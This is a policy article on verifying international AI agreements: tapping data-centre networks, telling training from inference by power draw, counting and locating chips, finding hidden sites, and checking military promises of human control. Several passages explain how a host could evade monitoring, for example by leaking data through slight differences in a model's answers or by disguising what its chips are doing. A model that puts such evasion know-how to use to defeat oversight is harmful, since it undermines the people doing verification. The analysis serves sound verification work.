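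A host could still train a secret model inside the tapped data centre. It would have trouble getting the model out, because a trained model is a huge file and the host might have to account for any part of the traffic. But the taps would not stop the host from using the model inside the building and sending out a few short, valuable results.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

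The host will fear that a tap built by the inspector's country copies secrets, and the inspector will fear that one built by the host sends false hashes. A processor that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey that concluded that no single technique can adequately show that a capable adversary has not altered a chip during design or manufacture.

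The proposed solution lets each side use its own processors and watch the other's. The inspector's processor computes the hashes and sends them through the host's equipment, which passes them on at a steady pace so that the processor can't signal through their timing. A passive splitter, an optical part with no chip or software, sits on the fibre to the inspector and divides the light into two beams. One goes to the inspector and the other to the host, which hashes its own records and confirms that nothing except the hashes is leaving the building.

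Another splitter lets the inspector's processor confirm that the host's equipment has not changed the hashes. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the host from using its beam to interfere with the inspector's.

The tap also needs random numbers to overwrite the packet headers, and a side that chose them alone could hide messages in them. Each side therefore locks in a number before it sees the other's. The two devices then reveal the numbers and combine them by writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 1011 from the host and 0110 from the inspector give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

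Nobody has yet built or tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built hardware that filters traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Guards or sensors would also have to ensure that the building had no other connection to the outside, such as a hidden radio.

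The largest remaining gap is that a host could hide information in a model's answers. Chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so a model does not always give exactly the same answer twice. The secure facility therefore has to tolerate small differences, which the host could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips in full use could leak about 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make answers exactly repeatable, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already published software that does this for one of its leading models.

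### How many records to check

The secure facility could not re-run everything a large data centre does, but it doesn't have to. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* such records are all honest is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the inspector finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, *p* is 0.001. The chance that none of 3,200 checks finds a false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of catching the host. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks work as well for a trillion records as for ten million.

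About 3/*p* checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, where *p* is the share of records that are false. That means 300 checks if 1% of the records are false, 3,000 if 0.1% are, and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

Even 0.1% of a site's output can be a lot of computing. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each of the 200,000 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second. If an average answer has 1,000 tokens, the site gives about 35 billion answers a day, of which 0.1% is 35 million. To have a 96% chance of catching a host that falsified only a million answers a day, the inspector would need about 110,000 checks. Repeating the checks each day makes detection more likely. A host that falsifies 0.1% of its records and faces 3,200 checks a day has a 4% chance of escaping detection on the first day, but less than a 0.2% chance of escaping it for two days.

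The formula also assumes that the facility recognises every false record and never mistakes an honest one. If it recognised only half of the false records, the chance of success with 3,200 checks would fall from 96% to 80%. If it wrongly rejected one honest record in 10,000, 3,200 checks a day would produce about two false alarms a week. The agreement would therefore need a procedure for retesting suspicious records before anyone made an accusation.

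The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how likely whistleblowers are to report a violation. If 287 people knew of one and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues who face the same threats don't decide independently.

### What a chip's power draw reveals

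Network taps at the edge of a data centre record what enters and leaves it. Inspectors could measure the chips' power use to learn what happens inside. During training, a chip runs text forward through the model, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw falls briefly, and an instrument on the power cable can detect the dip. Inference needs only the forward pass and does not update the parameters.

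Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip. They clamped a probe around its power supply cables and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The chip ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. Software that had learned from recordings of some of the models then classified recordings of others as training, inference or other work with 97% accuracy.

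AI chips also measure their own power use, but the host's software reads those sensors and could report invented values or replay old ones. Using the inspectors' own probe avoids this problem, but the host has to give inspectors physical access to the chips and probably let them stay on site.

An accuracy of 97% is high for five seconds of data but too low for inspectors to act on a single reading. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so an error rate of 3% would produce about 500 wrong labels per chip per day. Inspectors would have to look for patterns over longer periods. Disguising a chip's activity also made detection less reliable in some tests, in this experiment and in related ones.

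The host has its own reason to worry about the probe, which is meant to protect secrets but could expose them. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research in which attackers used similar physical measurements to reconstruct a model's design and even its parameters. The two sides could agree on a slower probe, since the classification hardly suffered when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. They would still need to test how much information the slower probe revealed.

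### Learning only the permitted work

Gargiulo and Kulp's software needed examples of training to recognise it. In November, Kimpson (2026) reported a method that needs examples of only the work the host has declared, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The inspector records the chip's supply current during that work, and software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The inspector therefore doesn't have to guess what a cheat might try.

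Kimpson recorded the electrical current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours. The declared activities were reading prompts, writing answers and idling. Recordings from a separate test day included 188 periods of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among the declared inference. The software detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds.

The check raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, which produced no false alarms. A test that short can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour, which would be unmanageable at a site with thousands of chips.

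An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing triggered alarms almost continuously. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which prompt an inquiry and often have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration.

The software's accuracy depends heavily on its reference recordings of permitted work. In one check, software using references that were each recorded over a few minutes on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so inspectors would need recordings from several days. When the references left out one kind of declared work, the software usually raised constant alarms, which at least showed that something was wrong. Some faulty references were more dangerous because they caused the software to miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise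 the recordings and regularly test the software with training runs they arranged themselves.

This problem has come up before in arms control. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by comparing it with a template, but they first have to establish that the template is a real warhead.

Kimpson's experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters. A commercial data centre may serve many models to customers whose demands change by the hour, and inspectors would have to record every kind of work that the host wanted to declare.

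### From one chip to a whole site

Inspectors would find it much easier to put one meter on a site's main power supply than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results before the next step. The whole site's power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Ordinary inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because customers' requests arrive at different times.

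*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for the rhythmic rise and fall in power use that training causes. The rhythm's speed drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so the software adapts a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to track signals with a changing frequency. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. The power meter needed to take only two readings a second.

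At that rate, a site doing nothing wrong would produce about three false alarms a day, although combining many periods reduces the number. Other work can also have a regular pattern, including some inference that processes requests in large batches. If the agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect those too and could not reliably tell them from forbidden ones. The greatest weakness is that Kimpson, Baker and Graham took all their data from a model of a data centre and had no measurements from a real site with many chips.

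A limit on the size of training runs also requires inspectors to know how much computing took place. If *C* is the number of operations, *r* the energy each one uses and *E*₀ the energy that goes on cooling and other overheads, then the total energy is

*E* = *rC* + *E*₀

If *r* were fixed, an inspector could read *E* from the meter and calculate *C*. But the energy per operation depends on how the chip stores numbers and which numbers it multiplies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule even when the number format was known. A reading of 2.19 joules above the overhead could therefore mean anywhere from one trillion to almost two trillion operations.

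They then calculated an upper bound on how much hidden computing a power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chip's entire capacity for declared work, which is possible because hidden work might use a faster number format. Their experiments showed that the true value is at least 0.41. A power meter alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a chip has done.

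This check becomes more useful when combined with others. If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips and measure the resources it uses, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34. If they can also assume that any hidden work resembles that of a real language model, the bound falls to 0.071, and a better estimate of the overhead lowers it to 0.059. But re-running the work helps only if inspectors know how fast the host's chip was running, and no method of measuring this is ready for use. Without that measurement, the bound stays at about 1.

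No one has yet done an equivalent calculation for a whole site. If the best figure held for a site with 100,000 chips, the uncertainty would equal the work of 5,900 chips, which is still large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition.

These results support Baker and colleagues' 2025 judgement that telling training from inference is "too coarse-grained" to settle any of their four claims completely. Power meters are most useful for showing inspectors where to look. To prove a claim, inspectors would still need the records themselves and a way to re-run the recorded computations.

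Little money has gone into closing these gaps. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for related work. In the early 1960s, Project Vela received more than both sums combined in a single year. Companies could start by piloting the equipment in their own data centres and inviting outside experts to try to defeat it. The results would show which designs deserved more money before any government had to sign an agreement.

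### Military or civilian?

Even if an inspector confirmed that a site ran only inference on a declared model, its power draw would look much the same whether the work was civilian or military.

Records from a network tap reveal more than power meter readings because they include the questions people asked. In principle, a program in the secure facility could examine a sample of these records for military use and report only whether it found any. But armed forces would be very unlikely to agree to store their questions for examination on computers supplied by a rival, and the transparency-security trade-off is at its worst here. They would more easily accept a power meter because it reveals so little.

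Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a military model by its training data, for example by restricting data about weapons. Inspectors could then check the data in the secure facility without following every later use of the model. This might work for a large model that a government trained for war from the start, but not for a civilian model that an army fine-tuned later.

The methods are therefore better suited to rules that treat civilian and military work alike, such as a duty to test a model before many people use it, than to limits on how armies use finished models.

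## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Network taps and power meters can check only the data centres that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. A government that wanted to exceed a limit on AI training could similarly use data centres it had not declared.

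*How to Catch a GPU*, a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), identifies three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips that already exist. It compares eight proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them, and finds that most of the attention has gone to sites already under monitoring. Those sites are also the easiest part of the problem, because an agreement can require the owner of a known data centre to switch off the power if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. This option isn't available for sites that haven't been found.

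The paper considers only specialised AI chips and only technical feasibility. It does not explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was carrying out these tasks honestly on its own territory, which is a large part of the difficulty between rivals.

### Counting new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could start monitoring new chips today, because the most advanced ones depend on very few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. The machines are the size of a bus, and inspectors could keep a list of where each one is. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that supply a processor with data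 quickly enough for AI. Packaging plants then join processor and memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, and it is probably the best place to count chips, since each finished chip can get its own serial number there. After testing, the chips go into servers and the servers into data centres. More companies are involved at these stages, which makes counting harder.

Inspectors can check counts from one production step against counts from another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip needs eight stacks of memory and memory makers report delivering eight million stacks to a packaging plant. Inspectors would expect a million finished chips. If the plant reports 970,000, it may have spoiled the other 30,000, or someone may have taken them. A 3% loss would be normal in manufacturing, but 30,000 chips are enough for a large secret data centre, so inspectors would have to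 count the rejects as well.

If governments lost track of chip production, they could halt it as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is currently infeasible because such plants are too large and complex.

A correct count of chips doesn't show who ends up with them. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Other chips are smuggled after they are sold. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A researcher explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a company in a third country typically imports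 the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on.

### Checking where a chip is

Engineers can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes *t* seconds to come back and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

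*d* ≤ *vt*/2

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light does in optical fibre. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, since a slow network could also cause the delay.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that setting up a location verification system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET's *export controls* page summarises a comparison by the Georgetown University research centre, which favours timed signals backed by a small number of physical inspections. Inspections are needed partly because chips can't respond to signals while they are in crates. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification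 Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the signals give little information during shipping and storage, when much of the smuggling happens.

The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it from a chip could make another device respond in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead. They re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small tests, but these give little evidence of how well the method would work with millions of chips or against a government trying to defeat it.

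Even with a perfect key, the location would be approximate. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually good enough for export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. Under an agreement with China, inspectors would also need to know whether a chip in, say, Shanghai was in a declared building or an undeclared one across the street. They could find out only by comparing the signals with an inventory of every declared site and looking for chips that respond but appear in no inventory, or that have stopped responding.

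No American law required location checks in early December 2026, but Congress was close to requiring them through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill on 3 December. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

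The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods that would qualify: inspections, statements by the companies, or timed signals. A company's own statement is much weaker evidence than a signal, so the strength of the requirement would depend heavily on which method the department chooses. The committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version refers to "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips around, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound. The act would also only locate diverted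 chips, not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before operating.

The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives admitted privately, but never in writing, that they could meet it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips for government audits. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not said when companies must start using it.

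The act would be useful practice for a treaty, but it is one-sided. It applies to American chips abroad, while most of the chips that worry Beijing are in the United States. China would have little reason to accept the same checks until American companies accepted them at home.

### Chips made in China

China's own chip output is harder to count. Its industry is also concentrated, so inspectors could count its chips about as easily as TSMC's if Beijing let them in, but without access they would have to estimate the number from outside. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the main Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, produces Huawei's AI chips on older machines, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers kept gaining market share in 2025 in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, though lithography remained one of their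 weakest areas.

Besides causing resentment, American policy affects the search for undeclared chips. It limits the number of advanced chips in China, which leaves fewer to find. But it gives China a reason to replace foreign suppliers, whose sales records are among the best outside evidence of what Chinese factories can make. According to Eastland, the Match Act, another measure bound for the defence bill, would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools and require foreign companies to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Servicing also provides evidence, because engineers learn roughly how heavily a machine's owner uses it.

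*BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI compute by renting chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule issued in November limits such rentals. American officials can often ask to see chips in Malaysia or Brazil, and the company renting them out keeps records. If the rule pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips, Washington will know less about the computing they still have.

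Legal sales also leave records. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Officials know who was supposed to receive these chips, unlike smuggled ones. For verification alone, a licensed sale is therefore better than a smuggled one, though many in Congress would say the harm to American security outweighs this benefit.

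### The chips that already exist

An agreement would also have to deal with the chips that companies bought before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch has located far fewer, as the data centres in its catalogue hold only about 15% of the chips, or roughly three million.

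The catalogue covers only very large sites that researchers could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government that searched properly would find many more. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a company. It attributes about 1.1 million of these to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

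This limit is not very reassuring, because a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their peak speed, could train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in three or four days. In practice, the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners. However, the estimate assumes that known owners would declare all their chips, and a government planning a secret site might well get them from a well-known company.

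Satellites can find large data centres because AI chips produce a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power, nearly all of which becomes heat that is usually removed by rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out.

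A site with 1,000 chips needs about one megawatt and can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container and shows nothing unusual in a satellite picture. A program written by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit on this analysis alone, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

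Inspectors would also have to work out which data centres train AI, because most don't. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit a thousand large sites in a few years, but for small ones they would need a way to narrow the search. Electricity records can help, since data centres draw steady power day and night. However, cold stores and telephone exchanges do too, and a foreign government would need the host's permission to see the records.

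This kind of search is inefficient because the targets are rare. Suppose a country has 5,000 ordinary buildings that look like a one-megawatt data centre, and one real hidden site. A method that recognised the real site 90% of the time and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would produce about 100 false leads. Counting only buildings that a second, independent and equally accurate method also flagged would cut the false leads to about two, but would lower the chance of finding the real site to 81%.

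These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Informers may then be more useful than pictures. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But a small site needs few staff, so fewer people could report it.

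### When dangerous systems need less compute

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, finding hidden sites will become unmanageable before monitoring known chips or chip factories does. Inspectors can watch known chips one at a time, and there will still be only a few factories for some years, but hidden sites become harder to find as they get smaller.

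Whether this is already a problem depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Among the proposals they compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and the most permissive would allow up to 10^27. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, training would take roughly as long as this:

| Size of training run (operations) | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
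|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10^26 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

A government could exceed a limit of 10^24 within a month using a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building, but exceeding 10^27 would require a site far larger than those that satellites tend to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten's worry is therefore already justified for the strict proposals, but not yet for the permissive ones.

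The amount of time depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same results from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, it falls tenfold in 27 months. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in early 2029 and 10^24 in mid-2031. By then, it could be developed at a site that satellites probably can't detect, instead of one they can detect easily.

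The estimate has wide margins and covers only the years up to 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that most of the gains they could explain came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that still holds, small hidden sites will benefit less than the average suggests. But the pace may have increased, and better hardware lets ten megawatts support more computing each year. It seems safe to say that needs will keep falling, but any particular date is a guess.

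Monitoring new chips would be of limited help against hidden data centres. If no more chips could reach a hidden site, its stock would slowly wear out, but the compute needed for a given task could fall faster. If a tenth of the working chips failed every year, about 79% would still work after 27 months. If that compute requirement had fallen tenfold by then, the remaining chips could do nearly eight times as much as the whole stock could at the start.

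A government could also divide forbidden training among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways of locating chips, detecting large training runs and confirming the results of tests on models. They advise governments to track chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, partly because methods for training a model across scattered sites are improving. Sites with as few as 5,000 chips might then need monitoring.

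One remedy they consider promising is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could exchange data freely internally but have only a slow line to the outside. It could still answer customers, because even if each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, the whole group sends out only about eight megabits a second. Distributed training requires groups to exchange model updates, which could come to two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. One such exchange would take almost two days over a line of 100 megabits a second. The limit needs only small changes to existing equipment, but developers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and it does nothing about chips that inspectors don't know of.

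The danger from a small hidden site also depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. If each power mainly fears the other's lead, 10,000 secret chips matter little while the rival openly trains on a million. They matter more if the agreement caps training, because the hidden site could then overtake the open ones. If the aim is to keep everyone from building a model that can, for example, break into most computer systems, a small site is dangerous however large the others are.

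Scher and Thiergart judge that many agreements could be verified even if they were needed soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without technology that isn't ready. Harack and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that many agreements need no speculative advances, though some would require heavy investment in monitoring equipment. Both judgements are more plausible for rules about large data centres than for a strict limit that would have to hold for a decade.

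Each government could start by requiring its own companies to record who buys new chips and where the buyers install them. It could do this without waiting for the other, and could keep the records to itself until there was an agreement. Inspectors may later have to search for any chip sold without a record before then.

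## Promises of human control over weapons and whether they can be checked

Inspectors could count every chip in a country and still not know whether its drones choose their own targets. Governments have responded mainly by promising to keep a person in control. Such promises are easy to make because they don't require anyone to scrap a weapon or delay a programme.

### What governments have promised

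The United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers all military AI, from supply planning to weapons, and calls for legal reviews, thorough testing, trained operators and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Armed forces should also use AI within a responsible human chain of command. This doesn't require anyone to approve individual targets, since a commander who sends out a weapon to find its own targets is still part of a chain of command. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November revision omitted this.

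In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The statement is clear, but it doesn't cover the warning systems a president would rely on in making that decision, or conventional attacks on the other side's nuclear forces.

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 of them signed a declaration of 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets a government withhold almost anything. Although the declaration was not binding, neither the United States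 nor China signed it. The United States had endorsed a more modest document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not.

China's delegate told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control, so Beijing did not object to the principle. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the explanation of Jin Liang, a reporter at the official newspaper Beijing Daily. In Jin's view, Washington did not want rules that might slow its deployments, and Beijing thought that vague talk of "responsible use" would favour the countries already in the lead. Jin adds that each government feared the other would break rules that were hard to verify.

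The latest promise is the least precise. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no major operation should be launched unless a human is involved, according to a Reuters report on the Singaporean news site AsiaOne.

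These statements describe different rules. If a person had to take part in every military decision, software could not jam a radio by itself. A rule about major actions would let a few drones hunt for targets on their own as long as nobody considered the action major. A rule about launching operations would only require a general to give the order to begin, and software could then choose every target. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so no text shows which rule the presidents meant.

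None of the four documents and understandings defines what a person has to do to be in control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to break the problem down into who exercises control, when and how. Even a simple verb like "select" can be ambiguous. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy treated a weapon as semi-autonomous if a human operator selected its targets. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether selecting a target meant moving a cursor onto it or just saying "go" when the software offered only one.

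The pace of war also affects how much control a person has. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian. That is one target every 86 seconds, though planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. Twenty officers sharing the approvals equally would each have had almost half an hour per target, but two officers would have had less than three minutes. A government could describe either arrangement as human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

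### What the UN talks produced

Governments have been trying since 2014 to agree on something more exact in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible agreement. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chairman explained that the final definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. It would cover a drone that can search for any tank, but not one that can attack only the particular tanks an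 officer has picked out. This makes the definition hard to evade by relabelling a weapon, but a capability hidden in software is even harder for an outsider to check than an attack.

Under the agreed text, compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. The changes removed references to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The loss of traceability matters most for verification, because investigators can check little if a weapon keeps no record of its decisions.

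Governments already disagree about what the text requires. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that human control need not be constant or direct and that no state would have to share source code. Russia said states should decide the form of control for themselves, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft had left each state to investigate possible violations through its own internal procedures, with no role for outside inspectors.

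The review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on a set of rules, according to Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise under which experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

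The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, emphasised that a binding treaty is still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But most governments had wanted more, and in October 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

Antena 3 reports that the American delegation mentioned Trump and Xi's discussion of human control but hesitated to accept a binding treaty, while China was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol. This position carried little risk for China because Russia was very likely to block a protocol anyway.

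### Why an inspector can't tell by looking

An inspector who examined an armed drone could count its missiles and find its camera and radio, but would not learn whether a human chooses its targets. The physicist Jürgen Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the same aircraft can attack by remote control or by itself, and the only difference is whether its program waits for a human command before firing. Switching between the two may require only a new setting.

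Inspectors could try to check a promise of human control by reading the weapon's software, if the owner allowed it. Software for recognising targets consists largely of learned parameters that even its engineers can't easily interpret, and an army that gave it to a rival would be helping the rival learn to fool it. Any finding would hold only for the day of the inspection, because the owner could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

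A software update could make thousands of drones autonomous overnight, whereas putting a large force of bombs in orbit would have required visible launches. Gubrud and Altmann reply that a state would first have to test autonomous weapons on a large scale, which would be hard to hide. Observers might notice the flights but have trouble telling a test of autonomous drones from an exercise in which operators approved every target by radio.

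Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular wartime attack.

### Sealing the record of each attack

Altmann considers it practically impossible to prove in advance that a drone can't attack by itself. Since 2013, Gubrud and Altmann have therefore proposed checking afterwards whether a person controlled each attack.

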